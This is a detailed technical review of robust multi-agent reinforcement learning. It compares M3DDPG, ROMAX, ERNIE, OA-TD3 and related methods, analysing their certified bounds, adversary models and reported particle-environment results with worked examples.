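IBP's lower bound can be far too low even where the critic is linear. Suppose two hidden units both compute b + 2, with b between −1 and 1, and the critic subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. IBP treats the units as independent, gives each the range 1 to 3, and returns a lower bound of −2. CROWN-IBP works backward through the network to express the output in terms of b, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0. With a weight of β = 0.9 on IBP, the mixture gives −1.8. A gradient step would be exact here because the critic's output is constant.

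IBP has nonetheless worked well for image classifiers, because a classifier trained on these bounds learns weights that keep its intervals narrow. To test how specific this adaptation is to IBP, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with IBP at a radius of 0.3 and counted the test images for which a bound couldn't rule out an error. The share was 10.68% with IBP but 65.26% with CROWN, which is usually much tighter.

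ROMAX's critic has no comparable pressure to keep its intervals narrow. Its loss only measures how well it matches the targets, and the bound enters those targets as a fixed number from the target critic. The actor can move towards actions with a higher bound, but it can't change the critic's weights. The interval bounds could therefore stay loose throughout training, or get looser as the critic's weights grow. Sun and colleagues don't report the size of the gap at any stage.

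### The updates and the weight κ

ROMAX doesn't train on the relaxed critic alone. A weight $\kappa_i$ between 0 and 1 mixes it with the ordinary critic in both of MADDPG's updates. The actor still follows MADDPG's policy gradient, but the slope with respect to $a_i$ now comes from a mixed value:

$$M_i = (1-\kappa_i)\, Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i}) + \kappa_i\, \bar{Q}_i(x, a_i, a^*_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' joint action and $a^*_{-i}$ is the one that minimizes the relaxed critic within the ball. The critic keeps its squared error, with the target

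$$y = r_i + \gamma\Big((1-\kappa_i)\, Q'_i(x', a'_i, a'_{-i}) + \kappa_i\, \bar{Q}'_i(x', a'_i, a'^*_{-i})\Big)$$

In the target, the ball surrounds the actions that the other agents' target policies would take next. (The paper's version omits the star in the last term.) Setting κ to 0 gives MADDPG, and setting it to 1 trains on the bound alone.

In the actor update, ROMAX's worst-case term uses a ball around the actions that the other agents' current policies would choose, while the ordinary term uses their actions from the replay buffer, which may lie well outside that ball. M3DDPG perturbs the stored actions instead, so ROMAX's adversary is closer to the opponents the learner currently faces.

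auto_LiRPA's bounds are differentiable, so a program can compute how the bound itself changes with the learner's action. That slope includes the effect of the learner's action on each unit's range, and it doesn't need an exact minimizer of the real critic. M3DDPG has no such protection when its gradient step misses the minimum.

Sun and colleagues keep κ below 1 for stability, since the relaxation gap may be large early in training. Zhang and colleagues saw the same problem in classifiers, where training on IBP bounds alone often diverged because the bounds start out very loose. The usual remedies are to enlarge the radius gradually and to mix in the ordinary loss, as κ does in ROMAX.

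The danger is greater for a critic because its output becomes part of its next target. In a long task with rewards of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the correct value is about −100. Suppose the gap alone puts the relaxed critic's value 2% below the ordinary one, and the gap grows in proportion to the critic's weights. At κ = 1, each round of targets multiplies the old value by 0.99 × 1.02, or 1.0098, before adding the reward. This factor exceeds 1, so the values fall without limit. At κ = 0.25, the factor is about 0.995 and the values converge, but to about −198, nearly twice the correct size.

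The exact recursion can't diverge like this, but its convergence proof doesn't apply to ROMAX's targets, because critics that compute the same function can have different interval bounds. For example, a critic with all its weights at zero computes the same function as the critic that subtracts two identical units, but IBP gives a bound of 0 for the first and −2 for the second.

### Settings and computing time

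Sun and colleagues present ROMAX's lack of a step size as its main advantage over M3DDPG, whose results they found very sensitive to that setting. But ROMAX has three settings of its own: the radius ε, the weight κ and the mixture β.

The reported maximum radius is 0.1. The discount factor is 0.99, while the learning rate, layer width, episode length and batch size match the defaults of the released M3DDPG code. The words "maximum" and "minimum" suggest that the radius and β changed during training, as they do in certified training of classifiers, but the paper gives no schedule for either. It also gives no value for κ, which decides how far ROMAX departs from MADDPG, so anyone reimplementing ROMAX has to guess it.

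ROMAX adds little computation. Averaged over several random seeds, its iterations took 1.08 times as long as MADDPG's. This is plausible given how the bounds are computed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and that the backward part of CROWN-IBP adds about one more for each output. A critic has only one output, so it needs about three passes in total, fewer than a classifier with many outputs. Ordinary CROWN also uses a separate backward pass to bound each hidden unit, so its computation relative to an ordinary pass grows with the number of layers times their width, a factor of about 192 for three layers of 64 units.

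The 1.08 figure applies to these shortcut bounds, not to the linear program. Sun and colleagues report no timings for M3DDPG or for repeated gradient steps. With critics this small, a few extra gradient steps would probably add little time too.

### What the certificate covers

ROMAX's full title calls it "certifiably robust". For a given sample and learner's action, the bound certifies that no joint action within the radius can push the learned critic's output below the computed value. This is narrower than a guarantee about how the agent will perform.

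The critic only estimates the return, so its errors carry over to the bound. Suppose the training data never includes a partner pushing a load over a cliff, and the critic values that action at −0.5. A sound bound on the critic's output might be −0.8 even though the real return is −20. The bound is least informative for actions outside the training data, which new opponents are likely to take. The agent also discards the critic after training, so nothing checks the bound when the agent meets those opponents.

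Work on single agents distinguishes guarantees on Q-values from guarantees on the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes CARRL, a 2020 method that certifies lower bounds on Q-values with the same kind of calculation, and contrasts it with methods that certify the cumulative reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies for the stronger guarantee, a certified lower bound on the expected return, which ROMAX does not provide. It certifies a smoothed policy, which acts on observations with random noise added, and it supports only discrete actions.

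The radius also limits the certificate. The search is global only within the ball, although Sun and colleagues say that their method explores the approximate *globally* worst situation. If each component of a force runs from −1 to 1, and an opponent pushes fully right where the training opponent pushed fully left, their actions differ by 2, which is 20 times the maximum radius.

The ROMAX paper also claims that because the method maximizes a lower bound, "the original inner objective is guaranteed to be maximized". This is a mistake. Raising the lower bound improves the guaranteed minimum for the worst case, but a different policy may have a better worst case but a looser bound.

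In the worked example, suppose that one of the learner's actions leads to the critic above, whose true minimum is −0.5. Another action switches off every unit that depends on the partner, so its value is −0.6 whatever the partner does and its bound is exact. The first action has the better worst case, but its bound is only −0.68 under the linear program and −0.8 under IBP. A learner that maximizes either bound therefore picks the second action and gets a worst case of −0.6 instead of −0.5.

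A learner that picks the policy with the highest bound still loses at most the relaxation gap at the best policy. If the best policy has a true worst case of w and a gap of g, its bound is w − g. The policy with the highest bound therefore has a bound, and so a worst case, of at least w − g. In the example, the gap at the best policy is 0.18 or 0.3, depending on the bound, and the actual loss is 0.1. The claim requires training to find the policy with the highest bound, which gradient ascent on a neural network doesn't guarantee.

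The errors are probably also biased. The gap between the bound and the exact worst case is zero when the other agents can't affect the critic, and it tends to be larger when they affect many hidden units. Maximizing the bound therefore favours independence from teammates more strongly than maximizing the exact worst case does, and even the exact objective can discourage cooperation when the radius is too large.

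Zhang and colleagues make the corresponding claim about classifiers, that minimizing an upper bound on the worst loss guarantees minimizing that loss, and it needs the same correction. But a classifier's bound is directly useful because a positive margin proves that no allowed change to an image alters its label, while a critic's lower bound has no such natural threshold.

Once the ordinary critic is mixed in, the result is no longer guaranteed to be even a lower bound. In the worked example, the ordinary value is 0 and ROMAX's bound is −0.8, so κ = 0.5 gives −0.4, which is above the true minimum of −0.5. The mixture is a valid lower bound here only if κ is at least 0.625, and the necessary value varies from sample to sample. The appendix correctly notes that a mixture of IBP and CROWN-IBP preserves the certificate, but κ mixes a bound with the ordinary value, which isn't a bound. The mixture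 also enters the critic's targets, so the critic doesn't learn an exact worst-case value.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tested M3DDPG, ROMAX and another robust method against worst-case adversaries. All three did well against the adversaries used in their own training but failed against the stronger ones. The paper attributes this failure to the size of the deviation from the original policy, which makes the defence too conservative if it is large and too weak if it is small. The ROMAX paper reports no values for the bound.

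### Tighter bounds since 2021

The tools for computing these bounds have improved a lot. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a current verifier that tightens the bounds by letting the slope α of each lower line take any value between 0 and 1 and by splitting the set of allowed inputs into smaller boxes.

In the worked example, changing the second unit's slope from 0 to 0.2 matches the linear program's bound. The b terms then cancel, so the bound is −0.68 everywhere. Splitting the range at b = 0 can tighten the bound further. To the left, both units are off and the critic is exactly 0. To the right, the first unit is always on, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives −b + (b − 0.5) = −0.5, the true minimum. Splitting while keeping the default slope of 0 still gives −0.8 on the right.

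Splitting should suit critics because the other agents' actions have few components. For three opponents with two-component forces, halving every component once gives 64 boxes per sample, or 65,536 for a batch of 1,024. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, and that a backward bounding pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient pass. Splitting and bounding at every update would still add much more overhead than ROMAX's 8%. Xu and colleagues warn that optimizing the linear bounds typically takes far more computation, and *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes the same trade-off between IBP, which needs a single forward pass but gives looser bounds as depth increases, and CROWN and its successors, which are tighter but slower.

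A verifier could also measure the relaxation gap outside training. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier begins with a gradient search for a counterexample and computes bounds only if that search fails. For a frozen critic, the true minimum would lie between the lowest value found by the search and the bound from the relaxation. Zhang and colleagues report classifier error this way. In their best result for handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, attacks caused errors on 6.05% of images and the bounds could not rule out errors on 7.02%, so the true worst-case error lies between the two.

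Researchers have mostly applied the new tools elsewhere. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) cover methods that check a policy after training. They list multi-agent systems among the open challenges because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also note that a policy can be robust at every step and still fail as small errors build up.

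No multi-agent method from 2025 or 2026 appears to use relaxation bounds on a critic as ROMAX does. The closest recent papers are *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) and *TCRL* (2026). The first applies IBP to a Q-network, but the uncertain input is the state rather than another agent's action. The second relaxes the *policy* network to find which actions an agent might take when an adversary alters its observations. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists ROMAX in its references. But *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no method based on convex relaxation among its robust baselines, which include single-step gradient attacks, learned attackers, coordinated attacks on actions and a smoothness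 regularizer.

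## Regularizers and learned adversaries in place of the gradient step

M3DDPG and ROMAX both estimate how far the critic's value could fall if the other agents' actions shifted, and train the learner on that estimate. Other methods penalize the critic for depending too much on any one agent, or train a separate adversarial policy.

### Penalizing a critic that depends on its partners

Bukharin, Li and colleagues introduced a method called ERNIE in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. Its basic form shifts an agent's observation and penalizes the policy for changing its action in response. The version for unreliable partners, ERNIE-A, changes some of the agents' actions and penalizes the resulting change in a global Q function, which estimates the whole team's return. For discrete actions, the penalty is

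$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) = \max_{d(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{a}') \le K} \big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}')\big)^2$$

where $d(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{a}')$ is the number of agents whose actions differ. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times this penalty. A search over the critic's own values finds $\mathbf{a}'$, so the method needs no second network. For continuous actions, the paper suggests limiting the size of the shift and searching by projected gradient ascent.

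M3DDPG trains the policy to avoid regions where the critic is steep, whereas ERNIE-A flattens the critic itself. ERNIE-A's penalty squares the difference in value, so it treats improvement and harm alike. If one change would raise the team's value by 5 and another would lower it by 4, the search selects the improvement because its squared difference is larger.

The earlier stag hunt illustrates the effect of flattening. Cooperating earns 4 if the partner makes full effort and 0 if it makes none, while working alone earns 3. Suppose the partner makes full effort in 80% of the training samples and none in the rest, and the search changes only the partner's action. With λ = 0.16, the critic that minimizes squared error plus penalty assigns cooperation a value of 3.6 when the partner makes full effort and 1.6 when it makes none. As λ grows, both values approach 3.2, the average payoff from cooperating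 in the data.

A strong penalty moves the critic's estimate away from the worst case and towards the average case. The learner then keeps cooperating with a reliable partner, which it would not do under the unrestricted worst-case rule. But once λ exceeds 2.4, the critic also assigns a higher value to cooperating with an idle partner than to working alone.

Bukharin and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that no small group of agents should dominate the others' decisions, especially when the agents are interchangeable. This argument is reasonable for their main test, a grid of traffic lights, but it suits covert communication less well because Bob has to depend on Alice.

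### The greedy search over discrete actions

To find the worst change, ERNIE-A starts from the current joint action and tries every possible change by a single agent. It keeps the one that moves Q furthest from its original value, then repeats the search from there until it has made K changes. With N agents and |A| actions each, this takes about N|A|K evaluations of the critic. For ten agents, five actions and K = 3, that is 150 evaluations, compared with 8,441 for checking every allowed joint action. (This is the procedure in the pseudocode. The main text describes picking the K largest changes, which could mean a single pass.)

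The search considers only actions that an agent can take, so it avoids the negative probabilities that M3DDPG's gradient step can produce. It is also exact for K = 1, which Bukharin and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments.

For larger K, the search can miss failures that occur only when two agents deviate together. Suppose two guards watch a gate that needs only one. The team's value falls by 10 if both leave, but doesn't change if only one does. A third agent's mistake lowers it by 1. With K = 2, the search first picks the third agent's mistake. Neither guard's departure alone adds any harm after that, so the search stops at a loss of 1.

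Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE-A on four traffic lights by adversarially changing the action of one randomly selected agent 3% or 5% of the time. Agents trained with ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than agents trained normally or with random noise. The test doesn't cover joint failures, because the attack changed only one agent at a time, the case covered by training with K = 1.

### Letting the learner anticipate the attacker

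ERNIE's penalties can make training unstable, because a small change in the attacker's choice may cause a large change in the learner. Bukharin and colleagues respond by treating training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first knowing how a follower will react. The learner leads. The attacker's perturbation after n gradient steps, $\delta_n$, becomes a function of the learner's weights θ, and the gradient of the penalty R gains a second term:

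$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial \delta_n}\,\frac{d\delta_n}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary adversarial training and M3DDPG both keep only the first term, which leaves out the adversary's reaction. This omission is harmless at an exact minimum but not when the search stops early. In the earlier example, where the adversary gets only halfway to its best response, including the reaction corrects the learner's slope from 1 − a to 1 − 1.5a. This still differs from the exact worst-case slope of 1 − 2a, because accounting for a weak adversary's reaction doesn't make the adversary stronger.

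Bukharin and colleagues define the extra term for perturbed observations. It requires second derivatives, which ERNIE approximates with two additional backward passes. The greedy search over discrete actions has no such term, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which action the search selects. Adding the term to M3DDPG's raw gradient step would achieve little if the critic consists of ReLU units. Within each linear piece, the critic's slope with respect to the partner's action doesn't depend on the learner's action, so the predicted reaction is zero.

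The benefit of anticipation in experiments was uneven. These are rewards for traffic lights trained with COMA, an actor-critic method for teams, with standard deviations:

| Test condition | COMA | ERNIE without anticipation | ERNIE with anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | −93.97 ± 7.34 | −83.07 ± 3.52 | −78.39 ± 3.12 |
| Observation noise of 0.1 | −108.05 ± 8.68 | −84.66 ± 6.15 | −86.37 ± 7.10 |
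| Observation noise of 1.0 | −113.24 ± 5.82 | −101.37 ± 3.05 | −102.45 ± 3.45 |
| Changed car speed | −108.45 ± 3.98 | −91.69 ± 8.82 | −91.73 ± 6.84 |

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and anticipation helps only in the unchanged environment. On a larger six-by-six grid, anticipation raised the reward from −213.20 to −152.60 for agents trained with another algorithm, QCOMBO. For COMA agents, it lowered the reward from −319.16 to −337.25, slightly below the −330.55 that COMA reached without any penalty.

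### A player that controls the rewards

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trains an adversary that controls the model of the environment instead of the partners' actions. Each agent faces a "nature" player that picks the worst rewards for it from an allowed set. The theory also lets nature pick the transition probabilities, but the main algorithm covers only rewards. The agent maximizes its return under nature's choices, while the other agents follow their own policies.

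Nature's policy is a neural network whose output $\hat r_i$ replaces the observed reward in the critic's target:

$$y = \hat r_i(s, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, Q_i(s', \mathbf{a}')$$

Each update adjusts nature's weights to lower $\hat r_i$ and the agent's weights to raise its return. Nature can be trained without the critic's gradient because changing a reward doesn't affect the next state. For the same reason, training against nature cannot expose the agent to what happens when a partner goes somewhere unexpected.

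The worst case can also be uninformative. If every reward may vary by the same amount, nature's best choice is to subtract that amount everywhere, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged in episodes of fixed length. The experiments used a single noise level for the whole task, so this may well apply to them. Any benefit would then come from something else, perhaps nature's network averaging out the noise.

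In keep-away without noise, agents trained with the nature player occupied the target for about 5 steps per episode, compared with almost 17 for MADDPG and M3DDPG agents. At the highest noise level tested in keep-away, the agents trained with the nature player still occupied it for about 5 steps, while the others fell to about 1.4.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) also takes the worst case over models. It points out that teams face a further difficulty because the actions that are robust for each agent separately may not, when combined, be the team's robust joint action.

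### Harm that takes several steps

An adversary that plans can cause the learner a small loss now to set up a larger one later. Suppose it controls a teammate that can bump the learner twice. Each sideways bump reduces the learner's reward by 1, so two bumps cause a discounted loss of 1.95 with γ = 0.95. A bump towards a ledge reduces the reward by only 0.2, but the next bump knocks the learner off and reduces it by 10, for a discounted loss of 0.2 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.7. An ordinary critic estimates returns as if teammates will behave normally at the ledge, so a search on that critic chooses the sideways bump. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their attack, which also minimizes an ordinary critic's value one step at a time.

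Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, compared myopic and planning attacks that shift a single agent's actions. Both attacks search for the most harmful shift at every step. The myopic attack minimizes an ordinary critic, while the planning attack minimizes a robust critic, $Q_{\text{adv}}$, whose training targets are computed as if the attack will continue. The table gives average returns in simulated robot control for TD3, a standard single-agent algorithm, and for OA-TD3, the paper's robust version.

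| Task | TD3, no attack | TD3, myopic attack | TD3, planning attack | OA-TD3, planning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 3,435 | 719 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 | 1,938 | 740 | 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 1,110 | 621 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 5,984 | 2,941 | 3,228 |

The planning attack did much more damage than the myopic one. Both choose one shift at a time, but the planning attack's critic accounts for delayed harm. M3DDPG's critic learns from the same kind of recursion, so it should also account for delayed harm, although its single gradient step understates the harm at each state.

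OA-TD3 avoids training an adversary. For a deterministic policy μ, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\, Q(s, \mu(s)) + (1-\omega)\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s, \mu(s) + \delta^*)\big]$$

where $\delta^*$ is the most harmful shift that 15 to 20 projected gradient steps can find. (The printed update has a plus sign where minimizing needs a minus.) The weight ω, between 0.4 and 0.6, balances normal performance against robustness. ROMAX's κ has a similar role, but ROMAX mixes both values into one critic's targets. OA-TD3 keeps two critics, so the robust one still estimates a worst case.

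The policy gradients from the two critics sometimes conflict, meaning their dot product is negative. OA-TD3 then removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. For gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), this gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), whose average improves both objectives to first order. The plain average of the original gradients, (0, 0.5), would leave the first objective unchanged to first order. Removing this correction lowered the normal return in HalfCheetah from 12,088 to 10,458.

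If OA-TD3 searched over the partners' actions instead of the learner's own, it would be close to M3DDPG with a longer search and a separate robust critic. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. It would still learn only from episodes without attacks, so the critic would have to extrapolate to states that only a sustained attack reaches. A learned adversary that acts in the simulator can visit those states and observe the real rewards.

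### What a learned adversary costs

For a fixed policy, finding the best adversary is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary sees the state, chooses δ as its action and receives the negative of the learner's reward. Training it requires extra experience, and its task changes whenever the learner improves.

M3DDPG can give each agent a different imagined coalition of opponents and still train them all from the same episodes, because the coalitions never act. If the coalitions have to act, each agent needs its own episodes in which all the other agents are hostile, so the number of episodes grows with the number of learners.

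Training against a learned adversary can also fail badly. Nie and colleagues compared OA-TD3 with the learned-adversary method of Tessler and colleagues, reporting the better of that method's two versions for each test. With no attack, agents trained with the learned adversaries scored 705 in Ant and 1,461 in HalfCheetah, far below ordinary TD3, and in both tasks they also did worse than TD3 under the planning attack. In Walker2d and Hopper, they scored somewhat lower than TD3 with no attack but higher under the planning attack. Tessler and colleagues had reported gains in most domains even without disturbances, so the results seem to depend heavily on the task and implementation.

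Searching for an adversary instead of learning one requires less experience but adds computing time. OA-TD3 took 5.41 hours on Walker2d and TD3 took 1.87 for the same number of steps, though OA-TD3 matched TD3's normal performance after 2.70 hours. ERNIE's penalty on observations adds less computing time. In cooperative navigation, 50 episodes took 1.127 seconds with MADDPG, 1.829 with ERNIE and 3.250 with Bukharin and colleagues' own implementation of M3DDPG.

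### Recent adversaries for teams with discrete actions

An unrestricted adversary in a team can leave the learner with nothing to learn, as it can in covert communication. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this sabotage and illustrates it with a matrix game in which one of the adversary's actions gives the learner a payoff of −1 whatever the learner does.

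*Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) limits sabotage by charging the adversary a fixed price for each intervention. Its method, MARTA, learns when a fault is worth the price. It selects one agent i and a harmful action for it by solving

$$\arg\min_{i,\,a_i}\; \max_{a_{-i}} Q(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where $a_{-i}$ is the joint action of everyone else. MARTA thus rates each fault by the best that the remaining agents could still do. This reverses M3DDPG's order of moves. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they leave by different doors and 0 otherwise. In M3DDPG's objective, the learner picks a door and its hostile partner then picks the same one, so the value is 0. In MARTA's, the faulty robot picks a door and the other takes the free one, so the value is 1. The second calculation is less pessimistic, but it assumes that the healthy robot can tell in time where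 the faulty one is going.

Selecting one faulty agent also works with a critic the whole team shares. A shared critic has only one target per sample, so it can't treat a different agent as the learner each time, the way M3DDPG's separate critics do. Guo and colleagues therefore shifted every agent's action at once in their version of M3DDPG.

Other methods decide which agents to attack and when. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses two of them as baselines for QMIX, a common algorithm for teams with discrete actions. ROMANCE, from 2023, evolves a diverse set of attackers so the team doesn't adapt to just one. WALL, from 2025, trains against an attack that disrupts one agent and then attacks teammates, such as those whose policies change most in response. It also uses a learned model to pick the time steps when the attack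 matters most. ERNIE-A with K = 1 never trains against two agents failing together, so it cannot prepare a team for this kind of attack.

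## What the particle-environment experiments found

Researchers have tested M3DDPG and ROMAX in the particle environments under three main conditions. In cross-play, an agent meets opponents from other training runs, whose behaviour is unfamiliar but not aimed at that agent. In disruptive-adversary tests, researchers freeze the agent's policy and train a new opponent from scratch to lower its reward. In perturbation tests, the agents keep their usual partners and opponents, but an attacker shifts their actions slightly at every step. Perturbation tests most closely match what both methods train for, but they have the least data.

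| Test condition | M3DDPG compared with MADDPG | ROMAX compared with both |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar opponents | Ahead in four of four tasks in 2019; ahead in one of two in 2021 | Ahead in two of two tasks in 2021 |
| Opponents trained to exploit the agent | Ahead in four of four tasks in 2019; level in the one task tested in 2021 | Ahead in the one task tested in 2021 |
| Small shifts of actions | No clear difference in the one task tested in 2025 | No published test found |

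The M3DDPG team produced the 2019 results and the ROMAX team produced the 2021 results, and each team's own method ranked first.

### Cross-play with MADDPG in 2019

Li and colleagues trained both methods on covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. In each task, they played each method's agents against each method's adversary, for four pairings. They used the same 2,500 generated layouts of landmarks and starting positions for every pairing, so neither method could benefit from easier layouts.

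In all four tasks, the agents scored highest when they were trained with M3DDPG and the adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when they were trained with MADDPG and the adversary with M3DDPG. This is what one would expect if M3DDPG produced better policies for both sides.

Readers can't tell how large the improvement is, because Li and colleagues show the scores only as bars on a scale from 0 to 1 and don't give the original rewards or the range they used for rescaling. If the four pairings in a task averaged between −10.1 and −10.0, stretching them to fill the scale would make them look as different as averages between −20 and −10.

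The reported results also don't include the number of training runs or any error figures. Testing on 2,500 layouts measures each tested policy precisely, but two runs of the same algorithm can produce policies of quite different quality, and testing on more layouts doesn't show how large that variation is.

Even one run per task would be some evidence, though. If the two methods were equally good and the results for the two sides were independent, M3DDPG would have a 1 in 4 chance of coming out ahead on both sides of a given task, and a 1 in 256 chance of doing so in all four tasks.

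M3DDPG also had a tuning advantage, because Li and colleagues searched over three values for its step size. They don't explain how they chose among them. If they picked the value that scored best on each task in this same test, M3DDPG had three tries to MADDPG's one, and the chance of it winning everything rises to about 5%.

### Cross-play among three methods in 2021

Sun and colleagues published actual rewards, averaged per time step, with standard errors. They used five random seeds for each of MADDPG, M3DDPG and ROMAX, in predator-prey and physical deception. For every pairing of methods, they ran ten episodes with each of the 25 combinations of seeds, for a total of 250.

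In predator-prey, each cell gives the predators' reward first and the prey's second:

| Predators | MADDPG prey | M3DDPG prey | ROMAX prey | Predators' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.017 ± 0.012; −0.550 ± 0.017 | 0.160 ± 0.045; −0.502 ± 0.053 | 0.031 ± 0.020; −0.406 ± 0.025 | 0.174 ± 0.080 |
| M3DDPG | 0.307 ± 0.043; −0.718 ± 0.051 | 0.250 ± 0.048; −0.609 ± 0.060 | −0.043 ± 0.031; −0.290 ± 0.042 | 0.514 ± 0.158 |
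| ROMAX | 0.560 ± 0.032; −1.093 ± 0.037 | 0.428 ± 0.055; −0.936 ± 0.057 | 0.132 ± 0.020; −0.477 ± 0.026 | 1.12 ± 0.183 |
| **Prey's total** | −2.361 ± 0.230 | −2.047 ± 0.193 | −1.173 ± 0.083 | |

A method's overall score is the sum of its two totals. It is −2.187 for MADDPG, −1.533 for M3DDPG and −0.053 for ROMAX.

Predators trained with ROMAX earned the most against every kind of prey, and prey trained with ROMAX lost the least to every kind of predator.

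M3DDPG's advantage over MADDPG is less consistent. Its predators did far better than MADDPG's against MADDPG prey (0.307 vs. −0.017) but slightly worse against ROMAX prey (−0.043 vs. 0.031). Its prey did better than MADDPG's against all three kinds of predator. Their lead grew as the predators got stronger, from 0.048 against MADDPG predators to 0.109 against M3DDPG predators and 0.157 against ROMAX predators, which is encouraging for a method that trains against worst cases.

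The negative predator scores are odd, because predators in the standard task earn 10 points per catch and lose nothing. Sun and colleagues must have rescaled the rewards or added another term, such as a penalty for distance from the prey, so the scores don't translate directly into numbers of catches.

In physical deception, each cell gives the lone adversary's reward first and the two-agent team's second:

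| Adversary | MADDPG team | M3DDPG team | ROMAX team | Adversary's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.795 ± 0.017; 0.482 ± 0.005 | −0.689 ± 0.031; 0.248 ± 0.020 | −0.814 ± 0.032; 0.338 ± 0.020 | −2.298 ± 0.061 |
| M3DDPG | −0.742 ± 0.029; 0.225 ± 0.021 | −0.819 ± 0.018; 0.467 ± 0.004 | −0.839 ± 0.037; 0.271 ± 0.020 | −2.400 ± 0.050 |
| ROMAX | −0.572 ± 0.028; 0.128 ± 0.019 | −0.613 ± 0.033; 0.133 ± 0.019 | −0.512 ± 0.010; 0.283 ± 0.003 | −1.697 ± 0.048 |
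| **Team's total** | 0.835 ± 0.150 | 0.848 ± 0.139 | 0.892 ± 0.033 | |

The overall scores are −1.463 for MADDPG, −1.552 for M3DDPG and −0.805 for ROMAX. M3DDPG scores lower than MADDPG, the method it was supposed to improve. Sun and colleagues suspect that a poorly tuned step size is the cause, but they don't report the value they used.

Nearly all of ROMAX's lead here comes from the lone adversary, since its team's total is only 0.044 above that of the M3DDPG team. The totals hide a larger difference in how the teams did against their most difficult adversaries. There the ROMAX team earned 0.271, about twice as much as the M3DDPG team (0.133) or the MADDPG team (0.128). It earned less than the MADDPG team's 0.482 against the MADDPG adversary, but a robust method is supposed to give up some reward in such cases to do better against the strongest adversary.

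The M3DDPG team didn't show the same trade-off. Its reward fell from 0.467 against M3DDPG's own adversary to 0.248 against MADDPG's. The MADDPG team's reward fell by about as much, from 0.482 against MADDPG's own adversary to 0.225 against M3DDPG's. Both teams seem equally dependent on the kind of opponent they trained with, and M3DDPG's training did not visibly reduce that dependence.

### How certain the 2021 differences are

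In predator-prey, the M3DDPG prey's total was −2.047 ± 0.193 and the MADDPG prey's was −2.361 ± 0.230. The difference of 0.314 is about one combined standard error (0.300), so it is weak evidence that the M3DDPG prey performs better.

However, the errors printed beside the totals seem to describe mostly how much a method's score changes from one opponent to the next, so they are a poor guide to how precisely the experiment measured the total. For example, the MADDPG prey scored −0.550, −0.718 and −1.093 against the three kinds of predator, and the standard deviation of these scores is 0.227. Squaring that figure, adding the average of the squared cell errors and taking the square root gives 0.230, which is exactly the printed error. The same calculation reproduces the other 11 errors in the two tables to within 0.001.

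Combining the cells' own standard errors instead gives a standard error of 0.118 for the difference between the two prey totals, which puts the M3DDPG prey ahead by about 2.7 standard errors. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 25 combinations in each cell reuse policies from the same five seeds on each side. A single very good M3DDPG prey among the five would raise the average in all three cells. The evidence for a better M3DDPG prey is still stronger than the printed totals suggest, but it depends on five seeds per method.

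In physical deception, M3DDPG's overall score is 0.089 lower than MADDPG's, but that is only about 1.1 standard errors, even with the same correction of calculating the standard error from the cells. M3DDPG had no measurable advantage there, but the difference is too uncertain to conclude that it made the policies worse. The gap between the ROMAX and M3DDPG teams' totals is about as uncertain.

ROMAX's larger leads are clear by this measure. Its predators' total is about six standard errors above M3DDPG's, and its lone adversary in physical deception scores about nine above MADDPG's. Correlations between cells would shrink these margins but probably not eliminate them.

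### Opponents trained to exploit a frozen policy

Li and colleagues also tested the trained agents against adversaries that learned to exploit their weaknesses, which cross-play opponents don't do. In each of the four tasks, they froze the agents and trained a new adversary against them from scratch with DDPG. Each task has only one adversary, so this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

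The experiments also replaced the adversary's default rewards, which can give it other goals, with the negative of the agents' reward. In keep-away, for instance, the adversary is normally rewarded for being close to the target, which isn't always the best way to keep the agent away from it.

M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents in all four tasks once the adversary's training had converged. Li and colleagues plot reward over the course of that training but mention no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the curves would change with another random seed.

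The tasks also differ in how much an adversary can achieve. In covert communication, Eve doesn't have the key, so breaking the encryption is very hard however long she trains. In physical deception, Li and colleagues note that a clever adversary may be able to infer the target from the frozen agents' first moves.

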